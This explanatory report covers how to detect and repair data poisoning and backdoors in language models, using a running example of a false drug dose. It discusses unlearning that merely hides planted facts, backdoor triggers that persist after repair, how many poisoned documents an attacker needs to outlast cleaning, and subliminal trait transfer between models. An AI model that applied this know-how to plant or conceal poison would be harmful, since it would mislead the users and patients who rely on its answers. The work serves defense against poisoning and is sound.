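A repaired model may give the right answers because the error has left its weights, or because the repair only stops the error from reaching the output. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of the first case. Suppose one model learned that the World Health Organization began in 1948 and another learned 1949. After complete removal, nobody could tell from the weights which date a model had learned. In symbols,

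$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Here $Y$ is the answer in the training data, $\theta$ is the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a relearning test. It uses facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After the model has been trained to unlearn all of them, the tester retrains it on some ($T$) and asks about the rest ($V$). If the model can now recall the facts in $V$, they must still have been in the weights, since $T$ doesn't contain them.

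The researchers retrained Llama 3 8B on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. To allow for anything the retraining itself contributed, they compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

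For facts learned in pretraining, at least 88% of the accuracy came back after every unlearning method tested, as long as the method hadn't badly damaged other knowledge. These methods had hidden nearly all the information rather than removing it.

One of these methods trained the model on wrong answers, which is close to what the orvalin developer would do by training a model to answer "5 mg" instead of "50 mg". In the experiment, the original, true answers came back. If the same happened with orvalin, the model would go back to giving the false dose of 50 mg.

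Deeb and Roger also tested invented birthdays that they had taught the model by fine-tuning. They found signs that unlearning looks more thorough for such facts than for facts learned in pretraining. The false facts that negative preference optimisation removed in Rezaei and colleagues' experiment also came from fine-tuning, which is a reason for caution about that method.

The relearning test doesn't work on a single planted fact, because it retrains the model on some of the planted facts and asks about the others. If an attacker had planted false doses for 500 drugs, the developer could repair them all, retrain a copy of the model on 400 of the false doses, and ask about the other 100. But the facts would have to be independent. If every false dose were ten times the true one, the model would learn that pattern from the 400 examples and give the other 100 false doses even if it had never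 seen the poison. Giving a clean model the same retraining would show whether this had happened.

If the false doses came back in the repaired model but not in the clean one, the repair would only have hidden them. If they didn't come back, it would be harder to tell whether they were gone, because a different kind of retraining might still recover them.

In later work, Huang and colleagues also found traces of a backdoor after a repair, by looking at which words the activity in each layer made more likely. In a repaired agent, the original trigger no longer caused a money transfer, but words connected with the trigger still appeared among the ten strongest at some layers. This shows that the model still responded to the trigger internally, though it doesn't prove that the transfer could return. NEEDLE probably leaves similar traces, since it doesn't change the first 11 layers. Editing all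 the layers brought the insult backdoor to 0%, but the loss of capability rose from 0.2% to about 4%.

### How firmly a model holds a planted fact

Slocum and colleagues tried to make models give up planted facts. In one test, they told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the fact for four turns. Facts planted with synthetic documents mostly survived, apart from some of the absurd ones. Asking a poisoned model to check its own answers is therefore a weak way to find errors.

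Letting Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering made no consistent difference either. In one example, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still answered 450°F.

The researchers also examined the models with probes, small classifiers that learn to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Ordinary probes classified most of the planted facts as true and the original facts as false. For a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 facts they hadn't planted for comparison. They repeatedly trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all the false events from after the model's training data ended and three of the five from shortly before.

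A wrong dose for an unfamiliar drug is probably closer to these plausible falsehoods than to a new law of gravity, so a probe might miss it too. But the models had trained on 40,000 documents about a single fact, and 250 pages in a large corpus may have a much weaker effect. When a probe did detect a planted fact, it may have reacted to the style of the synthetic documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

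In the gravity example, the model used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to find mistakes in a text that stated the law. The model had kept what it learned in pretraining, and this knowledge showed up in a different task. If a developer plants a correct dose over a false one, the false dose may likewise remain and reappear in other tasks.

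### When the repaired model passes every test

Suppose the repaired model gives the right dose in every answer, table and letter the developer tries. If it makes no mistakes on $n$ randomly chosen prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate on prompts of that kind is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 prompts, the limit is 0.1%. It applies only to prompts like the ones tested, so 3,000 questions in English provide little evidence about discharge letters in Spanish and no useful evidence about a rare trigger.

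Passing these tests can justify using the model for the tasks they cover, but it can't show that the false dose is gone from the weights. A hidden error and an erased one give the same answers until something makes the hidden one reappear.

How much this matters depends on whether anyone trains the model again. If the developer keeps the weights private and never trains them further, an error that stays hidden in all normal use does little harm. If the developer publishes the weights, other people will train the model further. A hospital might fine-tune it on old discharge letters, some of which repeat the 50 mg dose or other errors from the same source. The hospital would then need to repeat the orvalin tests on its own version before doctors used it.

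## When does full retraining remove the poison, and what does it cost?

Retraining from scratch avoids the doubt about hidden errors, because a model that never trained on the 250 orvalin pages has learned nothing from them that could resurface. But this applies only to the pages the developer has found, and the new run costs about as much as the first.

### What deletion guarantees

Let $D$ be the dataset, $F$ the records that the developer deletes, and $A$ the training procedure. The random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the batches, are $s$. The new weights are

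$$w_{\text{new}} = A(D \setminus F,\; s)$$

This calculation uses no record in $F$, so the resulting weights have the same distribution as if the developer had never collected those records. That is the strict standard Bourtoule and colleagues set for unlearning. This match holds for any kind of poison and any network.

The guarantee covers only the records in $F$. Any bad record the search missed goes into training again. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026), a comparison of repairs for mislabelled data, defines retraining as training on the samples left after a filter removes those it identified as wrong. Good records can also end up in $F$. If the filter flagged some accurate leaflets about orvalin, the new model is not trained on those either.

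Deleting a record also removes only its direct influence. Suppose the developer had used the poisoned model to write post-training examples, and one was a discharge letter prescribing 50 mg of orvalin. The new model could learn the false dose from that letter even with all 250 pages deleted. A reward model built from the old weights could also pass on the error. The developer would have to check or replace everything made using the old model.

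### 500 images with a white corner

Goel and colleagues, who defined the identified fraction $\alpha$, tested what happens when it is below 1. They call the task corrective unlearning, which means repairing a trained model when the developer knows only some of the bad records. They assume the known records are a random sample of the bad ones, which would be roughly true if staff had carefully checked a random part of the dataset.

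In symbols, their two measures of a repair, accuracy on the affected inputs and accuracy on all others, are

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{corr}} = P\bigl(M(x) = y \mid x \in \mathcal{D}_m\bigr), \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{retain}} = P\bigl(M(x) = y \mid x \notin \mathcal{D}_m\bigr)$$

Here $M$ is the repaired model, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its true label, and $\mathcal{D}_m$ is the set of inputs that the bad data affects. For a backdoor, $\mathcal{D}_m$ contains every image with the trigger. A good repair raises the first measure at a low $\alpha$ and leaves the second unchanged.

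The researchers used two kinds of bad data. For the backdoor, they took 500 of the 50,000 training images (1%), whitened 0.3% of each image's pixels in the bottom right corner, and labelled the images as class zero, which is "airplane" in CIFAR-10. For the second kind, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. They changed 5,000 images (10%) this way because changing fewer had no clear effect on new images. They then gave each repair method 10% of the bad images, then 20%, and so on up to all of them.

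Retraining had no effect on the backdoor until about 80% of the poisoned images were known. With 70% known, 150 poisoned images stayed in the dataset, and the retrained model still learned the backdoor. With all 500 known, retraining gave the best result of any method. For the cats and dogs, retraining improved steadily as $\alpha$ rose.

The table compares the five methods on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the average change in accuracy on unaffected images, in percentage points.

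| Method | Backdoor, few images known | Swapped labels | Other images, backdoor test | Other images, swap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the remaining images | No improvement | Steady improvement | +0.75 | +0.44 |
| Fine-tuning on the remaining images | Poor | Better than SCRUB | +0.97 | +0.79 |
| SCRUB | Poor | Worse than fine-tuning | +0.69 | −3.27 |
| BadT: random outputs on the known bad images | Poor | Poor | +0.29 | +0.23 |
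| Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) | Repaired | No improvement | −8.94 | −1.63 |

SSD shrinks the weights that are unusually important for the known poisoned images. It removed the backdoor even when only 50 of the 500 poisoned images were known, but it lowered accuracy on other images by about 9 points, from 90.5% to roughly 82%, and by 3.25 points on CIFAR-100. The method was sensitive to its settings, and the researchers tried 50 combinations for each result and kept the best.

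They repeated the backdoor test on PCam, a set of lymph node scans labeled as cancer or no cancer. This time SCRUB worked when few of the poisoned scans were known, because a model that moves away from the wrong label has only one other label to choose. This doesn't help with a drug dose, where a model that stops answering 50 mg could give many other wrong numbers.

### Why a backdoor returns and a label swap fades

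The two retraining results differ because of what remains in the data. In the backdoor test, every training image with a white corner is labeled "airplane". After the developer deletes 70% of these images, 150 remain with that label and no white-cornered image has a different one, so the network can still learn to associate the corner with "airplane" if 150 examples are enough.

For cats and dogs, the correctly labelled images compete with the wrong ones. Half of the cats start with the wrong label. After deletion, the wrong share is

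$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

This is one-third when $\alpha$ is 0.5, one-sixth when it is 0.8, and about 9% when it is 0.9. Each deletion moves the balance towards the truth, so the retrained model gradually improves.

Random labelling mistakes have no shared pattern. In their REM study, Schoepf and colleagues point out that a mislabelled image left in the data harms the model's answer only for that image. A few leftover trigger images, however, can restore a rule that applies to every image with the trigger.

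SSD, by contrast, works better on the backdoor than on the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues calculated the ratio of each weight's importance for the known bad images to its importance for the rest. A few weights had ratios of around 800 in the backdoor test, while none reached 200 in the swap test. Shrinking the few weights with high ratios breaks the link between the white corner and "airplane", and 50 of the 500 bad images are enough to locate them because all 500 have the same corner. The confusion between cats and dogs is spread over many weights that the network also needs for recognising the two animals.

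The orvalin pages share a feature with each case. All 250 make the same false claim, as the trigger images do, but 1,750 accurate documents contradict them. If the developer deletes 200 of the false pages, their share of the documents about orvalin falls from 12.5% to 2.8%. Retraining after an incomplete deletion would therefore probably help more here than it did against the backdoor, although experiments on image classifiers can't confirm that this holds for a false claim learned by a language model.

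It also matters which records the developer finds. When Li and colleagues attacked an image classifier with Witches' Brew, deleting about a fifth of the poisoned images stopped the attack, because those images had most of the influence. A real search could just as easily miss the most influential records. If it missed the pages that use only the drug's chemical name, for example, the model could still learn a false dose under that name. So the remaining poison may be harmless in one case and still work in another, even at the same $\alpha$.

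### Repairs that start from an incomplete list

In privacy work, researchers look for other methods that match retraining with less compute. A method can do better than retraining when only some of the poisoned data has been identified, and several groups have tried to build one.

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) improved SSD in two ways, the first of which reduces damage to the rest of the model. SSD divides a weight's importance for the known poison by its importance for the whole dataset. If SSD wrongly estimates the importance for the whole dataset as close to zero, the ratio becomes huge and SSD shrinks a weight that the model needs. Potion estimates importance from how strongly a weight affects the length (norm) of the model's output vector. An earlier version of SSD used the square of that length, which produces more extreme values.

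The second improvement is a rule for when to stop. The program edits a few more weights at each step and checks how often the model still gives the false label to the known poisoned images. It stops when that rate falls to a fifth of its original value. It doesn't aim for zero because about one in ten poisoned CIFAR-10 images really was an airplane, and changing the model's answer for those would make it less accurate.

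Accuracy on the remaining data would be a misleading measure of whether a repair worked, because some of those images are undiscovered poison with false labels. A successful repair stops the model from predicting those labels, which lowers measured accuracy just as damage to the model would.

The next table compares Potion with retraining on the images left after deleting the known poison. The figures show accuracy on images with the trigger, as a percentage of the accuracy of a model retrained without any poison. They are averages over tests with 100, 500 and 1,000 poisoned images, of which the researchers treated 10% to 100% as known.

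| Dataset and trigger | No repair | Retraining | Potion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, white corner | 18.2% | 40.7% | 93.7% |
| Imagenette, white corner | 12.6% | 25.8% | 97.3% |
| Imagenette, faint waves across the picture | 14.3% | 26.2% | 80.8% |
| Imagenette, patch in a random corner | 56.3% | 65.4% | 97.7% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), white corner | 11.0% | 39.8% | 70.8% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, SSD removed 83.4% of the poison but lowered accuracy on other images by an average of 5.68 points, compared with 1.41 for Potion. When only one poisoned image was known, Potion still removed 68% of the poison, though this varied widely between tests, and full retraining removed 19.5%.

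These results show that retraining isn't always the best repair. But they come from image classifiers poisoned with visible or simple patterns, and Schoepf and colleagues left out swapped labels because the mislabelled images have no common feature to remove. The later REM study included swapped labels, along with backdoors and random errors. Averaged over all three and over ten values of $\alpha$, models repaired with Potion gave the right label to only 49% of the corrupted images, and their accuracy on clean test images fell to 53%. Retrained models scored 54% on the corrupted images and 90% on the clean ones. Using Potion on the wrong kind of error would therefore badly reduce a model's accuracy on clean images.

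REM, which steers leftover corruption into added neurons and then switches them off, scored 81% on the corrupted images and 91% on clean ones. In one backdoor test with half of the poison known, the original network gave the attacker's label to 99% of the poisoned images before the repair. After five passes through the data, the backdoor had moved into the added neurons, and the original network gave that label to only about 10% of the poisoned images, the same as guessing among ten classes.

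Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, present a method called RELOAD, which they designed mainly for privacy requests where the company has already erased the records. The company keeps one thing from the original training, the total gradient over the whole dataset. Because gradients add up across records, a subtraction gives the gradient of the missing ones:

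$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(F) = \nabla \mathcal{L}(D) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(D \setminus F)$$

RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent in this direction, resets the weights most closely tied to the missing records, and trains the model further on the remaining data. In a test with 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, only ten of which were known, it restored high accuracy on triggered images.

This is surprising because the last stage trains on the other 90 poisoned images, which should bring the backdoor back according to the explanation in the REM study. The comparison with other methods is also unsettled. BadT did better than RELOAD on CIFAR-100 but used much more computation, and it had done badly in the tests by Goel and colleagues. Other groups would need to repeat the experiment before a developer could rely on the result.

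A developer who no longer has the training data can't delete anything from it. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, offer a repair for this case, called CUTS, which requires knowing the type of corruption. For a backdoor, the developer puts the trigger on a small set of new images with the attacker's label and trains the poisoned model on them, which makes the backdoor stronger. The change in the weights shows roughly which way the poison had pushed them, so the developer moves the weights in the opposite direction:

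$$w_{\text{repaired}} = w - c\,(w_{\text{stronger}} - w)$$

The program increases $c$ until the attack success rate on the new images is no more than 1%.

Mozafari and colleagues scored each repair by multiplying accuracy on clean images by the share of triggered images that no longer received the attacker's label. In a pretrained image model, CUTS averaged 90.3 out of 100 and Potion averaged 54.5. Potion did particularly badly when the poison made up a large share of the data. Further training on clean images generally left the trigger working.

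CUTS worked less well on wrong labels. In networks trained from random weights, it closed only about 35% of the accuracy gap between the corrupted model and a clean one. On Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs with many real labelling errors, it raised accuracy by 2.8 points, compared with 5.2 for ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 correctly labelled images. The method assumed that these errors were random, which they may not have been.

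### How many pages can stay behind?

Retraining on an incomplete list can still work if too little poison is left for the attack. If an attacker plants $K$ documents, the number that remain after cleaning is $(1-\alpha)K$. Suppose the attack fails with $T$ documents or fewer. Retraining then removes it if

$$(1-\alpha)K \le T, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \alpha \ge 1 - \frac{T}{K}$$

The gibberish backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues failed with 100 documents and worked with 250. With $T = 100$, the developer would have to find these shares:

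| Documents planted | Share the developer must find | Documents it must find |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 150 |
| 500 | 80% | 400 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 9,900 |

An attacker can therefore defeat a good search by planting more documents. If the developer finds 95% of 10,000 documents, the 500 it misses are still twice as many as the attack needed in those experiments. A language model can easily write the extra documents, although getting them past a developer's filters may be harder.

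The value of 100 comes from one experiment with one simple behaviour, so it can't be used as a general safety limit. Goel and colleagues planted their image backdoor with as few as 100 poisoned images, or 0.2% of the training set, so leaving 100 behind would not have been safe there. Planting a false fact that many accurate pages contradict might take more than 100 documents, and so might poisoning a model that trains on far more text for its size. The effect may also grow gradually, with no sharp limit.

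The developer doesn't know $K$ either, but it can estimate it with a method that ecologists use to count fish. It runs two separate searches and checks how many documents turn up in both. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ documents, with $m$ in common, then

$$K \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose a keyword search finds 200 false orvalin pages, an attribution method finds 150, and 120 pages are on both lists. The estimate of $K$ is then 250. The two searches together found 230 different pages, so $\alpha$ is about 0.92 and roughly 20 pages are still missing. The formula assumes that a page missed by one search is no more likely to be missed by the other. Both searches may well miss pages with unusual wording, in which case the true $K$ is higher than the estimate.

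### What another training run costs

A common rule puts the computation for a training run at

$$C \approx 6\,N\,T_{\text{tok}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $T_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of training tokens. Predicting a token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how each weight should change takes about four more. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, $N$ counts just those.

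The largest models that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion weights. At 20 tokens per weight, such a model trains on 260 billion tokens, which takes about 2.0 × 10²² operations. If one graphics processor (GPU) performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes 14,000 GPU-hours. The table extends this to larger runs and assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour. The speed and price are round numbers chosen for illustration. Doubling the price would double the cost, and doubling the speed would halve it.

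| Training run | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion weights, 260 billion tokens | 2.0 × 10²² | 14,000 | $28,000 |
| 8 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 500,000 | $1 million |
| 70 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million | $9 million |
| A very large run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $700 million |

Retraining is a reasonable response for many small models but extremely expensive for the largest. With 100,000 GPUs, the last run in the table would take about 145 days. A company that owns its GPUs doesn't pay the hourly price, but it can't use them to train its next model during that time.

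The cost of full retraining hardly depends on how much poison there was. Deleting 250 pages from 100 million documents shortens the new run by only 0.00025%, so the bill is almost the same as it would be for deleting a single page. If somebody finds another 30 false pages after the new model is finished, the developer may have to pay for another full run.

This makes the search worth spending money on. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of removing enough poison, the developer needs $1/p$ runs on average. At $p = 0.5$, the expected cost would be two runs, or $1.4 billion for the very large model. A better search that raised $p$ to 0.8 would lower the expected cost to about $870 million.

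The measured time savings from other repairs all come from small models. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, retraining took 50 minutes on average, fine-tuning 11 and SSD 2. On CIFAR-10, Potion took 11 seconds and retraining took 141. But finding the right settings can take as much time as the repair saves. A single run of SSD took 4.4 seconds in the same comparison, so running all 50 combinations of settings separately would have taken about 220 seconds, longer than retraining. Potion avoids most of this extra time by calculating the importance of each weight only once.

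### Costs outside the training run

The formula covers only pretraining. The developer also has to repeat post-training, because the earlier adjustments were made to the old weights. It can reuse checked examples of good answers, but reinforcement learning has to start again because it scores what the new model writes. The developer must also rerun every safety test, including those for problems unrelated to orvalin, because the old model's results don't apply to the new one.

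Customers that fine-tuned the old model, such as a hospital, also have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new one and check the results. If the developer had published the old model's weights, people who had downloaded them would keep getting the false dose until they replaced the model.

Meanwhile, the faulty model may still be in use. If $q$ people a day ask about the dose, and the model gives a wrong answer with probability $p_{\text{err}}$, the number of wrong answers over $d$ days is

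$$q\,p_{\text{err}}\,d$$

In the orvalin example, six months passed between the start of pretraining and the release. Suppose 40 people a day ask about the dose and half of them are told 50 mg. If retraining also took six months and the old model stayed in use, it would give about 3,600 more wrong answers, and each extra month spent searching for poison would add 600. The developer could withdraw the model immediately, but Goel and colleagues expect many developers to want uninterrupted service. A developer that keeps the old model running could prevent many of the wrong answers during retraining with a temporary fix, such as stating the correct dose in the system prompt.

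## What do studies of model collapse add?

A developer that fully retrains a model can reuse the old corpus without the 250 orvalin pages or collect a newer one. Language models now write much of the text on the web, so a newer corpus will include their output, and some of that output may come from the model the developer wants to replace.

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety that occurs when developers train each generation of models on the output of earlier ones. This output counts as contamination, not poison. Most of the studies measure a model's average error or the variety of its output and don't follow a planted falsehood, so they can't show whether "50 mg" would pass from the old model to the new one. They do show what repeated copying does to rare facts and when keeping older data helps.

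### Why copies of copies lose variety

Start with $n$ numbers from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Fit a new bell curve to them, draw $n$ new numbers from the fit, throw the old ones away, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood fit uses the sample's average as the centre and the average squared distance from that centre as the variance. A sample always lies a little closer to its own average than to the true centre, so the variance comes out slightly too small. After $t$ rounds, its expected value is

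$$E[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2$$

With $n = 100$, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, so about 37% remains after 100 rounds. With a million numbers per round, losing that much would take a million rounds.

The first widely known result on model collapse came from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). Its theorem uses a corrected fit that divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$, so the expected variance doesn't shrink, but the paper proves that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. This is possible because a few runs with very large variance keep the average from falling. In a typical run with $n = 100$, only about 36% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single run matters, not the average,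 because a developer trains only one series of models.

The centre of the curve also drifts. With the corrected fit and $n = 100$, its root-mean-square distance from where it started is about one original standard deviation after 100 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute this growth entirely to the drifting centre rather than the lost variance.

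Rare facts disappear for a similar reason. Suppose $k$ of $M$ documents contain a fact, and a perfect imitator writes $M$ new documents in the same proportions. The chance that none of them contains the fact is

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{M}\right)^M \approx e^{-k}$$

A fact in one document has a 37% chance of vanishing in a single round, compared with about 0.005% for a fact in ten documents. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare material "early model collapse". In "late model collapse", the output no longer resembles the original data and often has little variety.

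This kind of copying doesn't favour true statements over false ones. Before any deletion, 250 of the 2,000 documents about orvalin give the false dose, 50 mg. If each round consists of 2,000 documents copied at random from the last, the expected share of false ones stays at 12.5%. Eventually only one dose remains, and the chance that it is the false one is also 12.5%, though this would take on the order of a thousand rounds. A real language model may also exaggerate whichever answer is more common, which would make the correct dose more frequent here but less frequent if most pages were wrong.

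### From church towers to jackrabbits

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model continue each block with another 64. They used the continuations to train the next model, then repeated the process.

Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose at first, then fell back and levelled off at about 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, according to Schaeffer and colleagues' reading of the results. When each generation also got a random 10% of the original articles, the models became only slightly worse. In one example, the prompt was a passage about medieval church towers. The first model wrote about churches, with some errors, and the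 ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The researchers' use of beam search to generate the text probably contributed to this, because beam search looks for the most probable continuations and so passes over unusual ones. They suspected that repeated phrases might be the cause and reran the experiment with a penalty for repetition, but this doubled the perplexity. The later models also produced some text that the first model would almost never have written, so the errors went beyond lost variety.

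### What changes when the old data stay

Shumailov and colleagues had thrown away all or most of the original data in each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping all of the data. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. In one series of models, the new stories replaced the old ones, while in the other they were added to the original stories and those of all earlier models.

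The models got worse with each generation when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed as good as the first model or improved slightly when the data accumulated. The larger amount of data doesn't explain the whole difference, because models also got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old stories with enough new ones to match the size of the accumulated data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this test came from language models.

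Accumulation worked less well for images of faces. The error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the error for linear regression, in which each model learns from labels that the previous one produced, with some random noise. If $d$ is the number of weights, $T$ the number of records added in each round and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise, the test error after $n$ rounds is

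$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

When data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data at round $i$, so its noise shifts the weights by $1/i$ as much as under replacement and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The sum of these $1/i^2$ terms never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the first model's error has been multiplied by 100 under replacement and by 1.63 under accumulation.

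The same derivation has a worse implication for poisoned data. The fitted weights in round $n$ are

$$\hat w_n = w^* + (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{E_i}{i}$$

where $w^*$ is the true weights, $X$ the inputs and $E_i$ the errors that entered in round $i$. The errors in the original data, $E_1$, have a factor of one in every generation. If they are random noise, this does little harm, because they largely cancel out. A planted falsehood pushes in one direction and doesn't cancel, so every later model inherits it at full strength, both from the original records and from the labels that earlier models produced. Keeping the original data protects against collapse only as far as those data are right.

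### A small share of wrong data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They studied a single round of training on a mixture of real and "synthetic" data, and let the total amount grow. By synthetic they mean any data that don't follow the true pattern, whoever wrote them, so their result also covers planted errors. For linear regression with many more records than weights, the test error is roughly

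$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2 c^2$$

where $n$ is now the number of records, $p$ the synthetic share, and $c^2$ a measure of how far the synthetic data are from the truth. More records shrink the first term but leave the second as it is. Past a certain point, a larger dataset therefore no longer improves the model, unless the developer also reduces $p$.

The doses of orvalin show where the second term comes from. A regression model trained on 1,750 records of 5 mg and 250 of 50 mg would predict the average, 10.6 mg. Its error would be 12.5% of the 45 mg difference between the doses, and more records in the same proportions would not reduce it. A language model instead gives a probability to each dose, so the arithmetic applies only loosely.

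Dohmatob and colleagues write that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause this kind of collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives their figure as 0.1%. The formula has no threshold at either value, since any fixed share of synthetic data limits how far more data can reduce the error. But that limit may be very low. At $p = 0.01$ with $\sigma^2 = c^2 = 1$, it is 0.0001, and adding data still helps until there are about 10,000 records for every weight.

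For the whole orvalin corpus, where $p$ is one in 400,000, the limit is about six trillionths of $c^2$, which is too small to show up in any measure of average error. But for questions about orvalin alone, $p$ is 12.5%. A developer could therefore find no sign of collapse in a model that gives a dangerous answer about one drug.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested GPT-2 and found that moderate amounts of generated stories in the training set slowed the model's improvement as the set grew. They expect the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment didn't go far enough to show it.

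### Eight meanings of collapse

Some of this disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, including any rise in error, a rise in error without limit, the loss of variety and the loss of rare data. In one experiment they discuss, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it counted this as collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

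Their own result also depends on the definition of collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. After 100 rounds of accumulation, the dataset is 100 times its original size and the regression error is 1.63 times the first model's. The same amount of real data would have reduced the error to about a hundredth of the first model's, so the model has collapsed by this definition.

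The other differences come mainly from what the researchers assumed about the data:

| Study | Training data in each round | Result | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues, theorem | Only the previous model's output | Variety disappears | Developers discard all earlier data |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, regression | Original data and all later output | Error stays within a limit | New errors are random and independent |
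| Dohmatob and colleagues | A fixed share of wrong data in a growing total | Error stops falling | The wrong data are wrong in a consistent way |

Schaeffer and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that new data replaces old data, because existing web data isn't deleted after a model is trained. They calculate that in the simplest copying model, the number of rounds before total collapse grows in proportion to the amount of data. With the text now available, collapse would take trillions of successive models. They expect some rare material to disappear, though they can't say how much, and they don't expect AI-written text to make future models useless.

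The results from 2026 are also mixed. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the output of diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step, remained stable when 90% of the data in each round was fresh and real. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that preventing collapse takes more human-made data than earlier work implied. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that even accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. Developers can't derive a safe percentage of AI-written text from these papers.

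### Does one particular error pass on?

*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) tested this more directly. The researchers poisoned a language model and had it generate training data for a second model. Less than 0.1% of the generated records contained the poison, even when 40% of the first model's training data was poison. A model reproduces a planted error mostly when a prompt relates to it, and the attacker doesn't choose the prompts the developer uses to generate data.

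This is reassuring for orvalin, since few prompts in a general collection would mention the drug. But the paper also presents an attack that spreads through generated data. Even a low share can amount to many records. If a developer generates a million, 0.1% is 1,000, which is four times the number of documents that planted the gibberish backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. And if the developer uses the model to write medical examples, prompts about doses will be much more common.

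An error may also pass on through text that people publish, as the microscopy phrase may have done.

In these cases the error is visible in the text, so someone who knew what to look for could remove it. Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger kind of transfer in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes their procedure:

1. Take a language model and instruct it to have some trait, for example by writing "You love cats." This is the teacher.
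2. Have the teacher do something unrelated, such as continuing lists of numbers.
3. Remove any output that refers to the trait.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on what remains.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In Cloud and colleagues' number experiments, the student model named cats more often after training only on numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that filtering for format alone removed 23–38% of the data, and that the student still picked up the trait. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B.

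The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model, and it almost disappeared when Qwen trained on numbers from GPT-4o. One explanation is that the instruction to love cats acts like a fixed list of numbers added to the teacher's internal activity, and that the student learns nearly the same list. The list would presumably have a different effect in a model with different weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) mentions another finding, that the transfer depends on the few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens.

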